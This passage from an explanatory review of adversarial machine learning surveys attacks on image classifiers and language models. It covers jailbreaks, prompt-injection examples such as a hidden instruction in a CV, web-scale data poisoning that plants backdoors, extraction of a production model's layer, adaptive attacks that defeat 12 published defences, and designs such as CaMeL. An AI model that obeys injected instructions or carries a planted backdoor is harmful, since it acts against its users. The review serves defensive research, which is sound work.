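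Doubling the noise would lower the required agreement to 96%, but the noise would be as large as the whole brightness range, and the network would have to recognise objects through it. A defender therefore gives up accuracy to get a larger guarantee. Each decision also takes many runs of the network. The proof shows only that the answer won't change, so a picture that the network gets wrong can still have a valid certificate.

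### Nine thousand papers and a plateau

By 2018, Carlini and others had shown that many defences didn't work, but the surviving approach was improving quickly. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 22 points between Madry and colleagues' model and late 2020. Carlini said in his talk that this trend had made him optimistic, and that extending it would have predicted about 90% four years later. Instead, progress slowed, and accuracy rose only eight more points by 2024. Carlini called this a plateau, which slightly understates the gain.

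Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem that any five-year-old can solve. The NIST taxonomy's figure is higher, for a shorter period, because it covers all of adversarial machine learning, including poisoning. On either count, lack of effort can't explain the slow progress. He suggested that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker has complete access to the model and can change any pixel.

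He was most troubled that leading conferences still accepted defences that didn't work, even though image classifiers should be easy to check. An attacker can follow a classifier's gradient straight towards its errors, whereas a security analyst has no automatic way to find every bug in a compiled program. Researchers had better tools for evaluating this problem than for almost any other in the field.

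Evans compared the field with older branches of security by asking what chance of success each allows an attacker. In Carlini's version, cryptographers aim for 2⁻¹²⁸, or about one in 340 trillion trillion trillion, and consider a system broken if the chance rises to 2⁻¹²⁷. In systems security the target is 2⁻³², or one in four billion, and 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, counts as a break. In machine learning the target is 2⁻¹, or one in two, and researchers call a defence broken when the attack always works. The leading CIFAR-10 model in 2024 gets 26% of attacked pictures wrong, close to 2⁻².

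The comparison is rough, because the machine learning figure is an average over pictures, some of which the model would get wrong anyway. But it shows that the best defences fall far short of what engineers in other areas of security would accept. Carlini likened the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, the mathematician who gave secrecy a precise definition in the 1940s. Image researchers have a precise formula for the size of a change, but Carlini's examples show that two changes of equal ℓ2 size can look very different to a person.

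### Are small changes the right problem?

Gilmer and colleagues, from Google and Princeton, made a more basic criticism. Well over fifty defence papers had assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may make only a small change to it. Gilmer's group looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible, and couldn't find a convincing one.

Many papers cited altered stop signs that might confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or add a border to get past a copyright filter, and viewers won't mind. A malware author only needs the malware to keep working. Evans's group had shown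 how much freedom this gives an attacker, using a program that randomly edited malicious PDF files and checked that they still did harm. One simple insertion got 162 of 500 files past a detector.

An attacker may only need to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. On the CIFAR-10 figures above, he would need about 19 tries on average against the ordinary classifier, but only 8 against Madry and colleagues' robust one.

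Researchers also tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits was then the best defence under the usual rules, and nobody had broken it. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. Croce and colleagues give a similar example with no attacker. In heavy simulated fog, an ordinary classifier recognised 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while three adversarially trained ones recognised between 22% and 39%. But Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

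Ian Goodfellow co-authored the criticism but disagreed with parts of it. He argued that ordinary test accuracy is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker will look for errors that are easy to find and repeat, however rare they are in normal use. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help security later. According to the paper, in 2014 he and his co-authors intended the small-change rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise to harder problems.

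The case for studying a toy problem is strong in principle. If a classifier can't withstand a 3% change to each value, there is little reason to trust it against an attacker who can do anything, and a simple problem at least lets researchers discover that a defence has failed. But the solutions have not generalised as hoped. The best defences directly optimise performance against one kind of small change, and Gilmer and colleagues found that they didn't seem to work against other kinds.

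## How did language models change the research?

From 2022, researchers in adversarial machine learning turned from image classifiers to language models. An attacker on a language model may want instructions for something dangerous, another person's files, or part of the model itself, but rarely a wrong label. These problems are closer to the ones Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to study, because the attacker no longer has to keep changes to the input tiny. They are also harder to measure, and many published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Some engineers have therefore stopped relying on the model to resist attacks and instead restrict what the software around it can do.

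### From wrong labels to unwanted actions

Researchers used to ask whether a small change to a picture could alter the label an image classifier gave it, but with jailbreaks they ask whether any input can make a language model produce something it should never produce. Attackers don't have to stay close to an original input, so they can write anything, at any length and over several turns of conversation.

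With prompt injection, researchers ask whose instructions a model follows. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder to defend against than a jailbreak. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing its user's harmful request. But if an agent finds a hidden instruction in an email and stops work, it blocks the attack and leaves its user's task unfinished. To finish the task, it still has to use the rest of the email.

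Agents also changed how researchers recognise a successful attack. Researchers can check whether an agent sent an email or transferred money, rather than having to read a chatbot's answer and judge it. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, allows such checks by using simulated accounts and tools. Researchers give the agent ordinary tasks, plant hostile instructions in the data it reads, and count how often it completes the user's task and how often it completes the attacker's (the attack success rate).

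### Poisoning data from the open web

In earlier work on poisoning, researchers often asked what share of the training data an attacker had to control. With large models, they also ask whether an outsider can get material into data collected from the web, and whether an attacker needs to add more as the data sets grow.

One way to poison a data set is to buy expired domains that it lists. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections in 2022, or about 40,000 of the 400 million pictures in the smaller one. Data set publishers can list a digital fingerprint of each file so that developers notice if it is swapped, but the fingerprint also changes when a website merely resizes a picture.

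The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may hardly grow as models and their training sets get larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents planted a working backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The experiment suggests that a bigger data set doesn't dilute the poison, contrary to what many people had assumed.

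The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so a more harmful one might need more poisoned documents. Researchers outside the leading companies cannot easily test this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars, and a careful experiment needs a clean run for comparison. Developers also train language models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one.

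### What a paying customer can extract

The word-weighing filter could leak its weights to anyone who saw its scores. Researchers now study how much of a secret commercial language model an ordinary paying customer can recover. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer.

Their method relies on the model's last step, which turns an internal list of h numbers, z, into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary:

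scores = W × z

W is a table of parameters with one row per token and h columns, and every list of scores is a weighted sum of those columns. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h may be only one or two thousand, so someone who collects more than h lists can work out h, and then W itself up to a change of coordinates. The researchers did this for two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20, and found values of 1,024 and 2,048 for h. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. The attack proved that secret parameters can leak, but it wasn't a practical way to steal a model, because one layer isn't enough to run a copy.

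Even defining training data extraction has become harder. Researchers used to ask whether a particular record was in the training set, and could check by retraining a small model without it. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that can recount the plot of Harry Potter, which it may have learned from reviews and encyclopedia articles without training on the book.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

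Rando and colleagues subtitled their paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that the field had already struggled with a simple problem, small changes to images, and that with large language models (LLMs) it has taken on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Jailbreaks illustrate all three difficulties.

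An attacker on an image classifier has a precise task, which is to raise the loss L(x + δ, y) while keeping the change δ within a bound ε. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is:

find any text x for which H(x, f(x)) = 1

Here f(x) is the model's response, and H is 1 if that response is harmful. The condition no longer includes the bound, because a harmful answer is unacceptable however the question is worded. It also no longer includes the correct label y, and nobody has a formula for H. Some inputs meet the condition without revealing any weakness. If an attacker supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attacker has learned nothing new. In some studies the attacker can also retrain the model or remove parts of it. That would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers.

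Even with an agreed definition, finding the worst input is hard. Someone attacking an image model can follow a gradient because brightness varies almost continuously, but a word can't be changed by a small amount in a given direction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known automated attack that makes 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to find one such addition. Lowd and Meek's algorithm sent about as many to a spam filter in 2005.

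Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better jailbreaks than programs do. This is also a problem for defenders, because adversarial training needs a program that can generate strong attacks throughout training, and a certified defence needs a bound on what the attacker may change. Developers of language models mostly train against known attacks or add filters.

To evaluate a defence, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each response is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless to the attacker. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a developer builds a filter that resembles the judge, the filter blocks the responses that the judge would have counted as successes, so it scores almost perfectly whether or not it stops anything else. Usefulness is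 also hard to measure because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks. Many models are commercial products that their owners update without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis. They add that researchers have lost a useful check on their own work. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it entirely, so if a classifier appears to withstand unlimited changes, the test is faulty. Attackers of language models already have no limit, yet automated attacks often fail even against undefended models. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study narrower problems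 on open models and to test each kind of harm separately. Some benchmarks combine copyright infringement and toxic language in a single score, although some developers never tried to prevent copyright infringement.

### Objections to the argument

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections, one of which is that the field is now studying the right problem. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for language models too, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they chose to study attackers without such limits. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack is valuable when the potential harm is clear. But they think that scientific progress requires smaller problems with exact definitions, and that researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised image researchers for studying an attacker who doesn't exist, whereas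 language model researchers study real attackers but find it much harder to tell whether a new defence is better than the last.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. Some outputs, such as instructions for building a bomb, are never acceptable from a language model, whereas an image classifier's label "cat" is right for some pictures and wrong for others. Some developers therefore try to detect signs inside the model that it is about to produce something harmful. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard to define what a model must never produce, because an attacker can split a dangerous question into parts that are each harmless. They also note that adaptive attackers evaded similar detectors for altered images.

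Some companies accept that the model itself will remain vulnerable and surround it with filters and other safeguards, some of them secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system whose parts they can't see. They cite earlier cases in computer security where companies kept researchers out and serious breaches followed.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to jailbreak. Rando and colleagues answer that developers may have reduced the average rate of failure but have barely improved the worst case, and that most models still produce harmful output under attack. This answer is more moderate than their subtitle. A company that mainly worries about casual misuse benefits if most attempts now fail. The worst case matters more when one success could do great harm, and Rando and colleagues expect such cases to become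 more serious as models become more capable.

### Why prompt injection has no general fix

Prompt injection avoids some of these difficulties, because an unauthorised payment is easier to recognise than a harmful paragraph. But it has a cause that nobody knows how to remove. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the popular comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because SQL injection has a complete remedy.

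In that remedy, a website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database fixes what the command does before the text is filled in, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in this process marks which tokens are commands and which are material to work on. If a job applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him, the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

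Developers can put markers around the untrusted text, or train the model to ignore instructions inside it. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither rules one out, because the markers are only more tokens and training only changes probabilities. *StruQ* (2024) tried to copy the database remedy directly by giving the model separate inputs for the prompt and the data, and training it to follow only the prompt. But the separation still depended on what the model had learned, and when Nasr and colleagues attacked it a year later, they succeeded in every case they tried.

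David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. His argument applies to current language models and might not apply to models with a different design. Until such a design exists, he advises developers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes work and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

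### Twelve defences and a determined attacker

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 existing defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, by adapting an attack to each. Most of the attacks were programs that proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

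| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| Relies on a secret test | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed every time |

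Most of the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adapted attack raised it to 96%. The rates differed because designers had usually tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with general attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. Carlini, Tramèr and others had found the same fault in 13 image defences five years earlier, and Nasr and colleagues think language models are tested worse now than image classifiers were a decade ago.

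The rates aren't comparable between defences because each test followed the original designers' set-up. The attackers also had ample computing power, so the results show that a determined attacker can get through but don't show that a typical one will. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters because they block unsophisticated attacks and need few resources.

The experiment supports what Rando and colleagues say about defences but complicates their account of attacks, because programs broke most of the 12. People still did better, collectively succeeding every time on a selection of the tasks, compared with 69% for one of the programs. The two papers share authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, so they aren't independent.

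### When more attacks make a weaker defence

He and colleagues found that training a model on a larger collection of working attacks generated by program doesn't necessarily help it resist new ones. They ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

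He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, which also covered a second model and a second training method. But in two of those three, the gaps were only one and two tasks out of 40, so most of the evidence comes from one comparison.

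The likely explanation is that an attack program earns a reward for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, it keeps using it. Both programs include checks intended to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. The defending model then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by strategy and adds a reward for new ones:

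extra reward = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 or 0, and E runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well the collected strategies explain the new attack. A reworded old attack has an E near 1, so it scores almost nothing.

In He and colleagues' tests, attackers who repeatedly revised their attacks on PIPETTE-trained agents succeeded on at most 10% of tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* reports that these attackers were limited to about 250 tries per task and used a small model to write their attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a bigger budget might succeed more often. The result is much better than those of the 12 earlier defences, but it comes from PIPETTE's own designers.

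Training against attacks can also make an agent less useful. In He and colleagues' first experiments, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% to 30% afterwards, probably because it had learned to give up when data looked suspicious. PIPETTE mostly avoids this, and the Qwen model completed slightly more tasks after training than before. Other losses are harder to notice. In *SecFid*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can avoid obeying a hidden instruction either by treating it as text or by dropping it. An assistant that translates a letter should translate every sentence, including one that looks like a command. If it leaves that sentence out, it still passes a test that only checks whether it obeyed the command.

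### Limiting what the system can do

These defences try to make a model, or a filter in front of it, recognise an attack. Engineers can instead accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and build the surrounding software so that this does little harm. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It separates control (which steps the agent takes) from data (the material those steps handle).

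*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged language model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the channel's messages to a quarantined language model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
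3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, and allows or blocks the message.

A hidden instruction in the channel can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the channel. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels and policies are meant to handle this case. For example, a policy might block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. Neither model has to detect the attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

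CaMeL's protection depends on its policies and what they can express. The policies apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily require that an agent closes every ticket it opens before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection if someone has tricked the user into pasting in a hostile one.

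### What the limits cost

Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a firm with hundreds of internal tools has to write and maintain a policy for each.

The loss of usefulness varies greatly by task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it comparatively modest on AgentDojo. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a test on newly written cases in which the agent completed only 27.5% of its users' tasks with CaMeL. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% in that test. The filter PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks and kept usefulness at 90%. Someone protecting a bank account might still choose CaMeL, because the filter has to recognise each attack and a determined attacker can look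 for one it misses.

Some tasks conflict with the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever his manager's latest email says, the planner can't write the steps, because they are in untrusted data that it isn't allowed to read. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar problem, because each click depends on what appeared after the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models had without the restriction.

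Foerster and colleagues also found that an advertisement can still trick the agent by imitating a cookie notice. The agent then follows a branch of its own plan and clicks on the attacker's link. The attacker only has to supply false information, not add an instruction, because the agent acts on what it sees. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it can't check a click in the same way because a click has no fixed meaning.

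The security benefit also depends on how engineers build the system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control modelled on CaMeL and found no clear fall in successful attacks, though the paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. Published tests of such designs have relied heavily on fixed sets of attacks, the practice that made the 12 earlier defences look strong. CaMeL should withstand adaptive attacks better than those defences did, because its interpreter enforces rules that persuasive text can't change, but few researchers have tested this.

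There is little public evidence that companies use CaMeL in their products. In 2025 Tallam and Miller called it a promising prototype, and in most of the later work researchers extend it or test it on benchmarks. Its general approach has spread further than the system. David C recommends the CaMeL paper to developers, along with a simpler rule from an online discussion. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use. That would stop the attacker from forwarding the inbox, but it would also prevent the assistant from dealing with the email on its own.

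## What is the case for studying machine learning security now?

The usual argument for urgency is that people are coming to depend on learning systems that nobody knows how to secure. It combines five premises:

1. Known attacks have no general fix.
2. Deployment is growing, both in the number of users and in what the systems have authority to do.
3. One flaw in a widely shared model reaches every product built on it.
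4. Insecure designs are costly to replace.
5. Research takes years.

If these claims are true, researchers should study the problem before people depend completely on machine learning, because work that starts after the first serious losses will produce results years too late. Researchers and government agencies have made parts of this argument since 2006, in increasingly urgent terms as the technology has spread.

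### From a question to a warning

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure. They noted that the question applied to web services and virus detectors as well as spam filters and intrusion detectors, because all of them used learning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues went further, stating that using machine learning for security decisions "introduces new vulnerabilities in large scale systems". They showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

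In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) argued that if "we hope to use machine learning as a general tool", then "it is incumbent on us to investigate" how well it performs against an adversary. They added that users who notice a failure may abandon the system, but that the risks can be greater if nobody notices.

Within a few years, researchers were making the case without this condition. An early version of Papernot and McDaniel's survey, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), describes a "broad and pressing call to advance a science" of the subject. In the 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues repeated the call, explaining that "ML is now pervasive" but the technical community's understanding of its vulnerabilities remained limited.

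Carlini changed his mind about the timing of this research. In an October 2018 talk, *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, he drew mock lessons from successful attacks. The first was to stop classifying dogs with neural networks. He extended it to all images and then to audio, advised against giving attackers any access to the model, and concluded "Give up." He closed by saying that machine learning gives "amazing results" but has "significant vulnerabilities", and made no claim about urgency.

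Five years later, in his talk *Computer security in the age of large language models*, Carlini predicted that machine learning would be "deployed at massive scale in the next few years". He had once thought his research would improve safety "in some distant future", but said this was no longer the case. He concluded, "Now is the time to study the security of ML", and added in brackets a call to apply ML to security as well. He spent half of the talk on each direction, so he was not asking researchers to abandon either.

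Government agencies now make similar claims about agents. David C wrote in December 2025 that "we are on a path to embed genAI into most applications". In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments" when it announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

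These agencies also conclude from the premises that organisations should hold back on adopting agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises introducing agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. The two conclusions are compatible, and slower adoption would give researchers more time. But a reader who accepts all five premises could reasonably think that restraint matters more than research.

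### How well the premises hold up

Many defences against adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection have failed against adaptive attackers, which is good evidence that these attacks have no general fix. The evidence is weaker for some kinds of extraction, which a company can limit by restricting its interface, as OpenAI did.

The growth in deployment is harder to measure, at least for agents. CISA's notice contains no count. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked the public whether agents were "widely deployed on the open internet" and how to track the volume of their traffic, which suggests it had no reliable count of its own.

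The growth in authority is easier to see. NIST describes agents as models with software that lets them take "a range of discretionary actions", sometimes with little or no human oversight. The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes an attack in which a phishing email gets an agent monitoring someone's mail to download malware. The attack requires an agent that can both read mail from strangers and fetch files, whereas a chatbot that can do neither could at worst write a bad reply.

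Barreno and colleagues described the danger of shared models in 2006. If many organisations use the same public intrusion detector, an intruder can test an attack on his own copy and know that it will pass undetected everywhere else. They also noted that a detector that learns from everyone's traffic adapts to a new attack sooner than one that each organisation trains alone. Sharing helps with repairs too, because a company that hosts a language model can update it once for all its customers.

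Using different models gives only limited protection, because attacks often carry over from one to another, as Papernot notes in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018). But a flaw that reaches every product does more harm in some than in others. Someone who hijacks a translation tool gains much less than someone who hijacks an assistant with a company's passwords.

How hard it is to replace an insecure design depends on which part is insecure. A hosted model is easy to replace, and developers do it regularly. Published parameters are harder to replace because nobody can recall the copies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a podcast interview with Carlini, the host Nathan Labenz says that many AI safety advocates value open models but doubt that developers can make very capable ones safe enough to release irreversibly. The product around the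 model may be the hardest part to replace. If a company has reorganised its work around an assistant that can read and do everything, it will have to reorganise again if the assistant loses half of its permissions.

The decade spent on image classifiers shows that research takes years. Such slow progress is a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to doubt that more research of the same kind will help. The argument for urgency depends on research eventually producing something useful. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told researchers working on language models that they had a harder problem than his own field had and "maybe less time". He advised them to choose a problem that didn't require solving adversarial examples first.

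### An illustrative model of expected loss

A simple formula shows why authority matters so much:

expected loss = deployments × attacks per deployment × success rate × damage per success

The numbers below are invented. They compare a chatbot that only answers questions with an agent that can read mail and make payments.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks per deployment each year | 100 | 100 |
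| Success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $10 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss each year | $200,000 | $10,000,000 |

An attack on the agent is a tenth as likely to succeed as one on the chatbot, but each success does 500 times as much damage, so the expected loss is 50 times as large. The agent's developers would have to reduce the success rate to 0.04%, or one attack in 2,500, to match the chatbot's expected loss through better defences alone.

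They could instead limit the damage. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model has direct access to its tools, and to judge the impact by the worst the attacker could do with them. If ordinary software caps the damage at $50 per attack, the expected loss falls to $100,000, half the chatbot's, even though the model is no more secure.

The four factors affect each other. An agent that can make payments is a more attractive target than a chatbot, so the number of attacks will probably rise along with the damage. Attackers can also retry. Carlini gives the example of an image classifier with 70% accuracy under attack. An attacker who tries four times has a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴) if the attempts are independent. Against the agent in the table, 35 independent attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

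Defenders can make it harder for attackers to retry. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. More broadly, Papernot uses the term "work factor" for the effort an attack takes relative to the attacker's resources. Early research on evasion considered this effort, but most later work ignored it, probably because images are so quick and easy to alter. Each attempt may take much more effort when an attacker has to keep up with a changing intrusion detector.

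The formula also gives only an average, which hides the effect of sharing a model. Suppose each of the 1,000 products has a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. The expected number of flawed products is ten, whether or not they share a model. If the flaws are independent, the number will rarely exceed 20. But if all the products run on one model and the flaw is in that model, all 1,000 will be flawed in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the other 99. Companies can plan for ten flawed products a year, but they are unlikely to have the staff or insurance for a thousand at once.

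The formula leaves out what the agent earns, so none of this shows that a company shouldn't deploy it. Papernot draws on the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who observed that no real system is perfectly secure and that defenders have to balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovery. By that standard, a loss of $10 million may be acceptable to firms that save $100 million. It is less acceptable if it falls on other people, such as the customers whose data the agent holds.

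### Four historical comparisons

Supporters of early research often point to older technologies that people secured too late. David C, for example, cites SQL injection. Security researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few were protected. After a decade of breaches, software came with better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. He fears the same pattern with prompt injection. His agency, the NCSC, warned that the breaches could exceed those of the 2010s, according to the trade association ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*.

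The comparison with SQL injection supports the claim that developers will adopt a technology widely before they protect it. It gives less support to the claim that research must start early, because SQL injection has a complete fix and the delay came from developers who didn't use it. Prompt injection has no such fix, so its wave of breaches might not end the same way.

Early internet protocols are a better example of a design that was hard to replace. The protocol that carries email dates from the early 1980s and lets a sender put any return address on a message. By the time forged mail became a serious problem, mail servers everywhere used the protocol, so engineers had to add sender checks on top of it and then persuade each operator to adopt them. A protocol is hard to replace because both ends of every connection have to change together, but a company can switch to a new language model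 on its own, as long as its products don't depend on the old one's particular weaknesses and permissions.

Memory-unsafe programming languages show how long a known flaw can last. C, which dates from the early 1970s, allows a program to write past the end of the memory reserved for an input. An attacker can exploit this flaw, called a buffer overflow, by using an overlong input to overwrite adjacent memory and sometimes run their own code. Safer languages have since appeared, but much important software is still in C, and rewriting it is slow and expensive. David C regards the buffer overflow as another case of a computer treating data as instructions, and cites a feature of ARM processors that labels memory by purpose and enforces the separation. The comparison with language models is limited, because nobody has built a "memory-safe" model that a careful developer could choose today, and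 a prompt injection can't be fixed by repairing a faulty line of code.

In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Shannon. The comparison suggests that researchers still lack the definitions they need to state the problem properly, which is a reason to do basic research and not to expect a quick solution.

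Cryptography also offers some hope that machine learning could become secure without a theory to explain why. In *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini explains that cryptographers can prove that AES, a standard encryption method, resists particular known attacks, but not that it resists every possible attack. They spent two or three decades attacking ciphers and fixing whatever failed, until they had a design that nobody could break. Carlini thinks securing machine learning this way would be harder, because a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas a model must first be useful. He also warns that comparisons between fields are risky, since the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

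### Could early research study the wrong threat?

Researchers who start before a technology is widely used have to guess how attackers will behave, and they can guess wrong. Thousands of papers assumed that attackers must make their changes to photographs invisible, a constraint that Gilmer and colleagues argued few real attackers face. In a smaller example, Papernot argues that designing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) to defeat machine learning makes little sense when attackers can cheaply pay people to solve it.

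Defending against real attackers is only one reason to study attacks. Carlini (2022), *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, separates three aims: making models more robust in general, against the worst possible attack, and against practical attacks. Only the last depends on predicting what real attackers will do. In *Some Lessons*, he adds that an adversary is a good way to estimate a system's worst case, because if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, chance alone won't either.

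Methods can also outlast the threat they were designed for. Carlini helped a group of students attack models that developers had tried to make impossible to retrain for harmful purposes, even for someone with the parameters. The students needed new techniques, but he says lessons from five or ten years of work on adversarial examples helped them succeed. The shared classifier that Barreno and colleagues worried about in 2006 is an even clearer case, because today's language models fit that description better than the spam filters of the time did.

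The objection still applies to research that optimises a defence for one narrow, artificial attack. Agents make that mistake easier to avoid, because researchers can study the permissions people actually give agents and no longer have to imagine an attacker in the distant future.

### Is ordinary security engineering enough?

CISA recommends managing the risks of agents within existing security frameworks and not giving agents broad access to sensitive data. David C likewise trusts ordinary software more than anything a model has learned. If long-established methods contain most of the damage, the case for a separate field of research is weaker.

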